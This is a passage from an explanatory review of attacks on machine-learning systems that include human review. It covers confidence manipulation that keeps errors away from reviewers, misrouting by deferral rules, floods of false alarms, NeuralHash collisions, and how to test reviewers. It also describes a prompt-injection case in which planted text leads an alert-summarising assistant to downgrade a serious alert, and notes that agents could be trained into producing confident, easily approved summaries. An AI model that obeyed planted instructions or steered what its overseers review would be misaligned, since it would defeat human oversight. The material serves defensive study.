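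Careless approvals could also affect later versions of an agent, because developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training could make agents produce more such summaries, and users would then be even less likely to review carefully. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible loop and don't report an actual case.

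### Losing the skill to take over

A reviewer who stops trusting a model has to rely on her own skill, which may have declined while she was using the model. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the knowledge they need to step in. Experienced people can also take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

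In the ten-task example, an attack on the first task did little harm because the person who took over had an error rate of only 0.1. If years of relying on the model had raised that rate to 0.3, the same attack would produce an average error of 0.37 instead of 0.19, even if the reviewer noticed the attack just as quickly and was just as right to stop trusting the model. The 0.3 is invented, and measuring the real rate would require testing radiologists without the software after they had used it for several years.

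## Can an attacker influence which cases a person reviews?

Reviewers can correct mistakes only in the cases they see. Few organisations can afford to have someone check everything, so most have people review a selection of cases and accept the model's answer in the rest. The system usually computes that selection from the same input the attacker controls. An attacker who wants a wrong decision in one case can therefore try to keep that case from reviewers, or send them so many harmless cases that they don't have time to check that one properly.

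### How systems select cases

Many systems use the model's confidence in each answer to choose which cases a person reviews. When the confidence score is below a threshold, the system defers the case, meaning it passes the case to a person. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) judge such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides alone, and its selective risk, which is the error rate on those cases.

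In one of their examples, an image classifier is right about 95 percent of the time. If it hands a person the fifth of the images on which it has the lowest confidence, it is right on about 99.5 percent of the rest. This kind of selection is attractive because a person who reviews only that fifth can catch more than nine-tenths of the classifier's mistakes.

Other systems select cases that look suspicious. A bank's fraud model might send payments with a high score to an investigator and let the others through. Developers can also train a separate model, called a deferral rule, to decide who should handle each case.

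When people review only the cases a model flags as suspicious, an attacker who gets the model to label a tumour "normal" also keeps a radiologist from seeing it. If people also review cases below a confidence threshold, the attacker must make the model confident in the wrong label. For example, a clinic might have a radiologist read every mammogram on which the model is less than 90 percent confident. An ordinary adversarial example may end up just past the boundary between "suspicious" and "normal", where the model is perhaps 55 percent confident, so the radiologist would still see it.

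### Making the model confidently wrong

An attacker can usually get past such a threshold by pushing the image further from the boundary. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes an example using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. A defence that rejected images with uncertain answers caught 96 percent of adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 1 percent of ordinary images. A later attack, designed to lower the uncertainty as well as change the answer, got past the defence 98 percent of the time, though it needed a notably larger perturbation.

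Galil and El-Yaniv showed that an attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. For each image, their algorithm checks whether the model's answer is right, then adds a tiny perturbation that lowers confidence in a right answer or raises it in a wrong one. If the perturbation would change the answer, the algorithm halves it and tries again. Accuracy stays the same, so a company that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

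In their strongest test on ImageNet photographs, nearly all of the 20 percent of answers in which the model was most confident were wrong. They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training which cases to pass on. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among the answers it kept rose from 0.67 to 8.29 percent, although no pixel value changed by more than about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. For 10,000 images, their figures work out roughly like this:

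| | Before the attack | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images the model decides alone | 7,780 | 7,780 |
| Wrong answers among them | 52 | 645 |
| Images passed to a person | 2,220 | 2,220 |
| Wrong answers among them | 594 | 1 |

The reviewer has as much work as before but finds almost nothing to correct. She might even conclude that she no longer needs to check the model's outputs.

An important limitation of this attack, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge, is that the attacker has to know which of the model's answers are wrong. Someone who wants one visible tumour missed knows the truth about that mammogram, but someone who alters thousands of images usually doesn't know the truth about each one. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the missing answers. Some attackers wouldn't need to know which answers are wrong. For example, someone who wanted to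 bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval.

The SelectiveNet figures are also for an attacker who has full access to the network. Galil and El-Yaniv tested a weaker attacker, who could see only the model's answers and had to build the perturbations on substitute networks. The error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose from 7.0 to 43.7 percent for one classifier and from 6.9 to 18.5 percent for another. The substitute networks had the same design as the first classifier, which probably explains much of the difference.

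Ledda and colleagues call this kind of manipulation an overconfidence attack when it lowers the model's uncertainty and an underconfidence attack when it raises that uncertainty. They tested only overconfidence attacks. Some of their targets measured uncertainty by running one network many times with random parts switched off, and others by comparing five separately trained networks. Both methods treat a case as uncertain when the answers disagree. The attack altered pictures until the answers agreed, without reducing accuracy.

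In another test, Ledda and colleagues mixed familiar kinds of images with kinds the network had never learned. A sensible system sends the unfamiliar images to a person first, but when the researchers perturbed those images strongly enough, some systems sent the familiar ones first. In a hospital, the unfamiliar images might come from a new type of scanner, and a radiologist's check would be most useful for these.

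Evidence is mixed on whether agreement between several networks is a good safeguard. Ledda and colleagues found that groups of five networks were the easiest target they tested, while Galil and El-Yaniv found groups harder to disrupt than a single network. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Ledda and colleagues mainly compared the groups with networks that switch off random parts.

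### Sending a case to the wrong person

A trained deferral rule may choose among several people as well as the model. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that give each case to whichever of the model and the experts seems best suited to it. The attacker perturbs the input either to cause any poor choice (an untargeted attack) or to send the case to a particular expert (a targeted attack). Montreuil and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose business partner is one of the experts and earns a fee for each case. An attacker who wants a tumour missed might instead send the scan to the least experienced radiologist.

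Montreuil and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 photographs with three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94 percent of the time on certain classes, and the third knew only a few classes. The table gives the whole system's accuracy under an existing deferral rule and under the more robust rule that the researchers propose.

| Attack | Existing rule | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
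| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Towards the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The perturbation affected only the deferral rule, and the model and the experts gave the same answers they would have given to the original picture, so the whole loss came from sending pictures to the wrong place. The proposed rule prevented much of this loss, but it lowered performance by almost 6 points when nobody was attacking. In tests on house prices and on finding objects in photographs, the protection caused almost no drop in performance.

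Montreuil and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Nobody can directly compute the best deferral rule under the worst possible perturbation in a reasonable time, so they train the rule on a substitute measure of error that is easier to minimise. Under some technical conditions, they prove that

excess error of the system ≤ ε₀ + c · ε₁.

Here ε₀ is how far the model falls short of the best model of its kind, ε₁ is how far the deferral rule falls short of the best possible score on the substitute measure, and c is a constant. Training the rule well on the substitute therefore brings the system close to the best result it could achieve under attack. But that best result may still be poor, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular case reaches the right expert. The phrase "optimal task allocation under adversarial perturbations" in the paper's abstract is easy to read as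 a stronger claim.

According to the abstract, attacks can also overwhelm experts, but the experiments don't measure this. A simulated expert stays equally accurate however many pictures it reviews, whereas a radiologist who suddenly received every case in the hospital would have to hurry or leave some unread.

### Filling the queue

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of overload. A bank handles 10,000 payments a day, and its model flags 2 percent of them, or 200. Five investigators work eight hours each, so they have 12 minutes per flag. Suppose 20 of the flagged payments are fraudulent and a 12-minute check always detects fraud.

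An attacker then makes 800 harmless payments look suspicious, so the same five people face 1,000 flags.

| Situation | Minutes per flag | Share of flags examined | Frauds found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 flags | 12 | 100% | 20 |
| 1,000 flags, full check of a random 200 | 12 | 20% | 4 on average |
| 1,000 flags, quick check of all | 2.4 | 100% | Depends on the quick check |

The quick check is the better choice if it identifies more than a fifth of the frauds. It may do so if most frauds are obvious, but the attacker's fraud could take 12 minutes to recognise.

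The model correctly flagged all 20 fraudulent payments. An attacker can therefore defeat the system without making the model misclassify a fraudulent payment, and improving the model's detection of fraud wouldn't help.

The damage also depends on what the bank does with the 800 flags nobody examines. If it lets those payments through, about 16 frauds succeed. If it holds them, 784 honest payments are delayed and the backlog grows by 800 a day. A manager under pressure from customers might raise the threshold until the model flags only 200 payments again, and some of the frauds might then fall below it. Checking the highest scores first helps only if the frauds score higher than the decoys, and the attacker has some influence over the scores of both.

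Ledda and colleagues mention a medical version, in which an underconfidence attack makes a model seem unsure about tumours and gives the doctor needless work. They left it for future research. Galil and El-Yaniv's algorithm already does something similar by lowering confidence in correct answers, although they didn't study its effect on anyone's workload.

### What security teams do with too many alarms

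Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks, have long had more alerts than they can comfortably check. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Twelve of the 20 surveyed agreed that the number of alerts from most detection tools was overwhelming, and four disagreed. Some centres received more than 100,000 alerts a day with fewer than 20 analysts.

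The 99 percent in the title is one analyst's estimate. Another participant said that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate, so the rate varies. Most of the unwanted alarms were what the interviewees called benign triggers, meaning that the tool correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity was harmless. At one centre, a customer sold a type of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't turn the alarm off, because a real attack would have set it off too.

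This distinction may help explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that such staff didn't regard false positives as a major problem. But a benign trigger takes up an analyst's time just as a plain error does. An attacker who wants to keep analysts busy could therefore use harmless activity that fits a rule just as well as a flaw in the tool.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million alerts that a US supercomputing centre recorded over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. In slides on the same work, Yang (2024) lists 227 confirmed attacks at the centre over 20 years. Even if all 227 had happened during those four years, there would have been about 500,000 alerts for each attack.

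People who see mostly false alarms may stop believing the real ones. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013. A new detection tool recognised the attackers' malware and raised an alarm. Analysts passed it to the security team, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this function is commonly turned off because teams that see many false alarms don't trust their tools to act alone. They think the security team may have doubted the alarm for the same reason, but one case can't show how much the number of alarms contributed.

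Analysts are often right about the alarms they do examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 staff real alarms from their own centre. The staff made correct decisions 83 percent of the time, although they could seldom justify them correctly. The 83 percent figure may be too high for a busy day, because someone discussing a single alarm with a researcher is probably more attentive than someone with hundreds still to check.

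The studies don't report that any of these centres faced a deliberate flood of false alarms, but they show that ordinary activity alone can use up most of a team's attention. An attacker would therefore need fewer decoys than in the bank example, where the staff began the day with exactly as much work as they could do. People who must approve many requests in a row from an AI agent can become similarly fatigued without any attacker.

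### Apple's plan to match photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would automatically select cases for people to review. It would compare photos that people uploaded to iCloud with a database of known images of child sexual abuse. The comparison used a perceptual hash, a short code computed from a picture that should stay the same when someone resizes or crops it. Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to turn each picture into a 96-bit code.

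*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes what would happen after a match. Apple would learn nothing about an account until it passed a threshold, initially about 30 matching photos. Apple's servers could then open low-resolution copies of those photos and compare them with the database again, using a second, independent hash. If the second hash confirmed the matches, Apple employees would look at the copies. They would disable the account and report its owner to a child protection organisation only if they saw abuse images.

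The threshold was meant to guard against accidental matches. Apple had found three false matches in a test on 100 million photos, but assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average. If false matches were independent, the chance of 30 in that library would be less than one in 10³². Apple allowed for even larger libraries and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would stay below one in a trillion.

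That calculation doesn't apply to someone who makes false matches on purpose. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* that this was feasible. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and built a stand-in database from the codes of 20,580 dog photographs. They tried to alter 10,000 unrelated pictures to match codes in that database, and succeeded with 90.81 percent of them. Some of the altered pictures had conspicuous patches of colour, but in many the change was hard to see.

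Struppek and colleagues warned that people could use such pictures to frame innocent users or flood a "possibly partly human" detection system with false alarms. Apple had prepared for forged matches. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, the database was secret, so an attacker wouldn't know which codes to aim for, although anyone who had a known abuse image could compute its code. A forged picture would also have had to match under the second hash. Struppek and colleagues attacked only NeuralHash, so their success rate doesn't show how many forgeries would have reached an employee.

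In Apple's plan, human review was the final protection against forged matches, accidental matches, and ordinary photos added to the database by mistake or at a government's insistence. Employees would decide only whether a photo showed child abuse, not whether it matched the database. A person can easily see that a forged match is, say, a picture of a dog, even if it fools the hash, so this review would probably have protected most users from a false report. It would have done less to protect the reviewers' time, because they would have had to look at about 30 pictures for each account flagged through forged matches, even if they rejected every one.

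Reviewers also couldn't have caught abuse images that hash matching missed. Struppek and colleagues found that slight changes to a picture could alter its hash enough to prevent a match, so no employee would have seen it.

Apple never put the system into use. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) recounts that the company postponed the plan in September 2021 after widespread criticism, much of it about privacy. In a December 2022 statement quoted by Gizmodo, Apple said it would not go ahead. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), the company explained the following August that it feared scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to bulk surveillance. Since no employee ever reviewed a flagged account, nobody knows how well the review would have worked or how many forgeries reviewers would have faced.

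The decision to drop the plan was also controversial. Two women whose childhood abuse had been recorded sued Apple, partly for abandoning NeuralHash, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). A US judge dismissed the case in July 2026 and said that protecting children was a matter for lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

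## How realistic are these attacks where systems have human oversight?

Few studies test attacks on systems in which a person checks the output. For their 2025 position paper, Fan and colleagues searched a public list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They sorted the nine using six categories, and none fell under "human-in-the-loop".

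The search probably missed some relevant papers, partly because the list covers only preprints from one server. Fan and colleagues kept the 5,719 papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 15 words, such as "human", "trust" or "confidence". They then used a program to score how closely each abstract resembled a short description of each category, set a cut-off of 0.4, and checked the results by hand. An abstract that mentions its human readers only in passing could easily score below that cut-off. The count for 2021 is zero, although Vadillo and colleagues posted their framework that year with "(and Humans)" in the title. The human-in-the-loop category is also empty for 2023, when McCoppin and colleagues published a paper on "Human-in-the-Loop Applications". Even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, relevant papers would still make up only about 1 percent of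 the list.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, read all 88 papers about attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Images were the test data in 63 percent of the papers. Only 5 percent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where defenders face real attackers every day. One paper in five included experiments on a real system.

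### Simpler ways to fool both the model and the reviewer

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to change an input so slightly that people can't tell it from the original. They found no convincing example, because the attacker usually had an easier option. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

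In several of their examples, the attack on the model fails because a person checks the result. A perturbation might make a cash machine read a larger amount on a cheque than is written on it, but a bank teller who compares the picture of the cheque with the transaction will reverse the transaction. An ordinary forgery, with the larger amount written on the cheque, would pass that comparison. Similarly, patterned glasses might fool the face recognition system at a guarded entrance, but a good mask could fool both the system and the guard.

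An attacker facing a human reviewer therefore has a reason to prefer methods that deceive people and models in the same way, as the forged mammograms discussed earlier do.

Gilmer and colleagues separate two requirements that researchers often treat as one. An indistinguishable perturbation produces an input that nobody could tell from the original, while a non-suspicious input only has to look real. The first requirement is stricter and assumes that a reviewer can compare the input with the original, which is rarely possible. A loan officer who reads a false application has never seen an honest version of it, so the applicant can change a great deal as long as the result is believable. A radiologist who has the patient's scan from last year can make a better comparison, but she still doesn't have an unaltered copy of the new scan.

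### What real attackers have done

Gilmer and colleagues argued from examples, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a security company's records. The company's phishing detector examines the logos, forms and layout of web pages, and sends pages it cannot classify with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 of them to the analysts.

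Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped something on 20. On some pages, they had left out the logo or the name. The researchers concluded that the attackers were unlikely to have used gradient calculations, though they accept that nobody can be certain how an attacker made a page.

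The 9,174 pages in the sample don't include any that the detector misclassified with high confidence, because analysts receive only the pages it classifies with low confidence. An attacker with a good gradient method would aim for a high-confidence error. The study therefore shows that many attackers use crude methods, but it can't rule out that a few use better ones.

Skilled attackers can also succeed without using gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners needed only 320 queries to the detectors, but two people had worked on the problem for 42 days. The third-placed team, a single person, finished within 12 days and used 608 queries. Researchers often measure the effort an attack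 takes in queries, which would make the winners' attack seem easier than the third-placed team's even though it took longer. The altered pages looked the same, so a visitor would have been as likely as before to recognise them as phishing.

Defenders also consider which attacks deserve their effort. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why anyone would prioritise defending against adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past detection.

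*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also states that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so the claim still rests on evidence from 2022.

### What an outsider can reach

To calculate a perturbation, an attacker needs access to the model, or at least to its outputs. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access in one of their projects. Only 4.1 percent reported that outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires. The figure rose to 34.6 percent when access to the model itself was not required. About a quarter reported that outsiders had no access.

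The number of queries also matters. Of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8 percent of respondents set a limit in that range. Most of the others who gave an answer allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Systems with a higher limit or no limit also permit these attacks, so the 4.8 percent figure understates the attacker's opportunities. About 29 percent of respondents allowed at least 100 queries.

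These figures cover outsiders but not employees or clients, who may have much more access. They also cover only access to the model. An outsider who can test a model a thousand times may still be unable to test the reviewer, who sees an altered case once and may report it.

### Why test attacks that nobody may have used?

Defenders of worst-case testing reply that attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working, so a system that is safe only because nobody has tried hard enough to break it could fail when someone does. In a 2019 *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, the medical researcher Sam Finlayson adds that these attacks are informative even if nobody ever carries one out, because a model whose diagnosis can be reversed by an invisible change hasn't learned what a doctor would consider relevant.

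*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose candidate changes, but acknowledges that real attackers may use trial and error. It assumes that they would follow much the same strategy but pick the changes at random. If so, a gradient attack can show defenders weaknesses before a slower attacker could find them.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others about how much a model's ordinary mistakes matter. The others pointed out that an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, so a defence that makes a model less accurate also makes this attack easier. A reviewer would find no tampering in such an input. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Gradient methods can find such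 errors reliably even when they are extremely rare among all possible inputs.

The disagreement has practical consequences because models that resist attacks are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate how much accuracy is worth giving up. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching to a resistant model. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that none fools the resistant one, and that all mistakes cost the same. The two models then do equally well when

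z = A × p.

If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and one input in 100 is an attack, using the resistant model is justified if it loses no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit is less than 0.01 points. A larger loss is justified when a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

Raff and colleagues leave the human reviewer out of this calculation. If she catches the same share of attacks as of ordinary mistakes, both sides shrink by the same proportion and the answer stays the same. The answer changes if she catches a larger share of attacks, as she might when the attacker hides an obvious tumour from the model but not from her. A resistant model then has fewer successful attacks left to prevent. She would catch fewer attacks that use forged tissue, but a resistant model wouldn't help much against those either,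 because the image itself shows a healthy breast.

### Seven settings compared

Whether an attack is realistic depends on what the attacker can access and how the reviewer can respond. The table describes typical systems, and its review times are rough estimates.

| Setting | What the attacker can change | What the reviewer sees | Time to review | Can someone undo the decision? | Is there a simpler attack? |
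| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology | Image files, with access to hospital systems | The images, the model's marks, often earlier scans | Seconds to minutes | A needless recall, mostly; a missed cancer, only if someone finds it in time | Yes: change the patient's record |
| Phishing filters | The whole page | Visitors see the page; analysts see pages the filter is unsure about | Seconds for a visitor, minutes for an analyst | A password, yes; stolen money, often not | Yes: blur or remove the logo |
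| Content moderation | The post and the account's behaviour | Posts that software or users have flagged | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but people may already have seen the post | Yes: crop or re-film the material |
| Credit decisions | What the applicant declares | The application, the score and perhaps reasons | Minutes to days | A refusal, yes; a loan already paid out, often not | Yes: false documents |
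| Malware analysis | The program, as long as it still works | Alerts and suspicious files | Minutes to hours | Staff can clean a computer but can't recall stolen data | Yes: standard tools that disguise a program's contents |
| Driver assistance | Signs and objects near the road | The road and the car's behaviour | Seconds or less | Not after a crash | Yes: cover or remove the sign |
| AI agents that ask for approval | Web pages, emails and files the agent reads | A request, sometimes without its effects | Seconds, many times a day | It depends on the action | Planted text is already simple |

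How careful an attacker needs to be depends on the risk and the time available. Fan and colleagues expect people to inspect answers closely when mistakes are serious and there is no hurry, as in approving a large payment. In low-risk work such as sorting email, people often accept suggestions without much thought, so an attacker can make larger changes. People under severe time pressure may follow the system even when the risk is high.

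Driving is the clearest case of time pressure, but Gilmer's stop sign example also shows that some attacks hide information from the person as well as the system. An attentive driver can still see the stop sign and brake if stickers make the car misread it. If someone removes the sign instead, a driver who doesn't know the junction has no more information than the car, so this simpler attack is also better at defeating the human check.

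In content moderation, the attacker has to get past more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence at Facebook, which look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and finally forbidden content. Most research attacks target only the last layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the response may be a ban, a deleted post, a puzzle to solve or nothing for a while. That makes it hard to refine an attack by trial and error. People who share pirated broadcasts, however, don't need to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues note that viewers of an illegal boxing stream will put up with obvious cropping, so the uploader only has to evade the detection software.

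Attacking the model itself makes sense in malware detection, because the attacker can often buy the product that contains it and study it at leisure. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers examined Cylance, an antivirus product, and found text associated with a list of harmless programs. Adding that text to malicious files made the detector accept them. An analyst might well have recognised the files as malicious, but analysts don't normally see files that the detector accepts.

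An applicant for credit has far fewer chances to experiment, since each application takes time and leaves a record. But the applicant can invent an income, which misleads both the model and the loan officer unless someone checks the documents. Raff and colleagues point out that a bank can often recover a loan it granted by mistake to an ordinary customer, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. In that case, reviewing the loan after paying it out helps little.

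A bank that wanted to disguise an unfair credit model, as Slack and colleagues did in their experiments, would already have all the access it needed.

### Money and insiders in medicine

Medicine has insiders with legitimate access and strong financial motives. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes how US doctors and hospitals send insurers codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and insurers detect fraud with software that is increasingly based on machine learning. Some providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. The article puts medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion.

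Choosing billing codes to get a claim paid isn't always clearly fraud. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to use the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended using the codes for the conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim can be true, in which case a reviewer who checks the claim against the patient's notes would find nothing to correct.

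The same article describes how human review could lead people to use adversarial examples. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a model rates a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest doctor could send a picture of another patient's melanoma. If the insurer then began checking that each picture showed the right patient, the doctor could send that patient's photograph with an invisible perturbation. In the researchers' demonstration, a perturbation changed a model's rating of a mole from benign, with over 99 percent confidence, to malignant, with 100 percent confidence.

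This comes close to the example that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find, in which an attacker needs a very small change because someone checks the input. An expert at the insurer could still notice that an obviously harmless mole had a strange label. In an earlier paper on the same subject, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues expect attackers to avoid this by choosing borderline cases, where even an expert reviewer would find their influence very hard to detect.

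Doctors often take several pictures and can hold the camera at any angle, so even here they have the simpler option of sending whichever genuine photograph the model rates as most suspicious. In the *FAQ*, Finlayson expects that many doctors who would hesitate to send a fake would be comfortable doing this. The *FAQ* also calls attacks on images hypothetical because, as of March 2019, Finlayson knew of no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. This may have changed since.

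Drug companies could have a similar motive. If a regulator accepted a model's reading of scans as evidence that a drug works, a company could perturb the scans taken after treatment. In their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cancer drug had earned as much as $1.67 billion within four years of approval. The company would already hold the scans, and the altered versions would still pass a check that they came from the right patients.

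Finlayson thinks people are much less likely to attack diagnostic models to hurt patients. The *FAQ* notes that people have known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few seem to have wanted to.

### Text that an assistant reads

AI agents and assistants are easier for outsiders to reach than a hospital's image files, because they read web pages, emails and documents that anyone can write. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that summarises security alerts and recommends a severity rating for each. Without stealing a password or breaking into a server, an attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later looks up. If the assistant follows them, it may downgrade a serious alert and never pass it to a human analyst.

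The example is invented, but the attacker wouldn't need to know the model's architecture or calculate anything. The attack also affects both routes to a wrong decision, since the analyst may never see the alert or may see it with a reassuring summary. When an agent asks for approval instead, the person can refuse, but people don't always do so.

### Incidents and demonstrations

Published lists of "real-world" attacks include both crimes and research. Raff and colleagues examined eight prominent cases, most from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. They asked whether each took place outside a laboratory and whether anyone meant harm. Many cases failed this test, often because academics had carried out the attack or because a real attacker could have reached the same goal more easily. The Cylance attack was more realistic, but its discoverers reported it to the company,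 and Raff and colleagues note that criminals may never have used such an attack.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports in August 2022, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides on the work, Apruzzese says the team found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. The search predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how often people have attacked assistants based on language models. A database of reported incidents is also most likely to miss attacks that deceive both the model and the human reviewer, because these may look like ordinary mistakes.

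Attackers have used cruder methods in practice, including phishing pages with blurred logos, spam in the form of images and altered copies of pirated broadcasts. They have also hidden instructions in research manuscripts, and the examples found in 2025 took only a word processor to write. By contrast, the evidence on perturbed saliency maps, forged scans and persuasive explanations of wrong answers comes from experiments.

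### When access makes the attack unnecessary

Attacks are most plausible where the attacker normally supplies the input, as with phishing pages, social media posts, malware, insurance claims and text that an AI agent will read. Crude changes are often enough, and the reviewer may see only part of what the attacker sent.

To attack one woman's mammogram, an outsider first has to break into the hospital's systems. Raff and colleagues argue that anyone with that access could change the medical record more easily than fool the model. The argument is strong for an attacker who only wants a wrong entry in the record. But a changed report contradicts the scan, and a doctor who reopens the images may notice. If the attacker forges the scan before anyone reads it, the report matches the images and carries an honest radiologist's signature.

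The argument is also weaker for an attacker who can access only the model. For example, a contractor who maintains the software that writes explanations might be able to change what appears beside a mammogram but not the patient's record.

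## What makes human review an effective defence, and how can it be tested?

A radiologist who checks a model's answers protects patients only if she stops the wrong ones, and a hospital has to test her to find out how many she would stop. Allahbakhsh and colleagues write about penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They argue that organisations should evaluate human review like any other security control instead of assuming that it works. They think its strength depends on workload, time pressure, the design of the screen, and whether the reviewer has evidence that didn't come from the model. Their paper offers a framework but no data, though some is available from airports, which have long tested the people who check luggage.

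### What a test should report

A test of the model alone gives the share of attacks that fool it. A test of the whole system has to follow each attack to the final decision. Suppose testers alter 200 mammograms that show visible tumours, and the clinic handles them like any others. These numbers are invented:

| What happens to the mammogram | Cases | Wrong final decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model still answers "suspicious" | 40 | 0 |
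| The model answers "normal" and nobody reviews it | 40 | 40 |
| The model answers "normal" and a radiologist reviews it on a quiet shift | 60 | 6 |
| The model answers "normal" and a radiologist reviews it on a busy shift | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 64 |

The end-to-end attack success rate is 32 percent. The clinic could truthfully report that its radiologists caught 80 percent of the wrong answers they saw, but most of the wrong decisions came from cases that nobody read. The 32 percent is also an average across workloads, and an attacker who could make every image arrive during a busy shift would succeed 38 percent of the time.

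A miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a radiologist who rejected every answer would never miss an attack. Testers therefore need to include ordinary cases that the model got right and count how often reviewers reject them. They also need to record the time per case, since a miss rate measured at five minutes per mammogram doesn't apply to a clinic that allows 30 seconds. They should report results by expertise too, because experience seems to protect radiologists better against false alarms than against missed cancers. Reviewers should also read comparable unaltered images, because some misses would have happened without any attack.

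Allahbakhsh and colleagues work through such a test for an assistant that summarises security alerts. The testers first run an alert without planted text to confirm that the assistant rates it as severe. They then add the text and repeat the run several times, because a language model's output varies. Their report should give the number of trials, the success rate, the exact configuration and, if a person takes part, how the output influenced that person's judgement. If no attack succeeds, the testers have learned only that these attacks failed under these conditions. They should test again whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

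Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If a reviewer catches all of n planted cases, the highest miss rate that is still consistent with her result, at the usual 95 percent level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14 percent. With 100 cases, that limit falls to 3 percent.

### Planted images at airports

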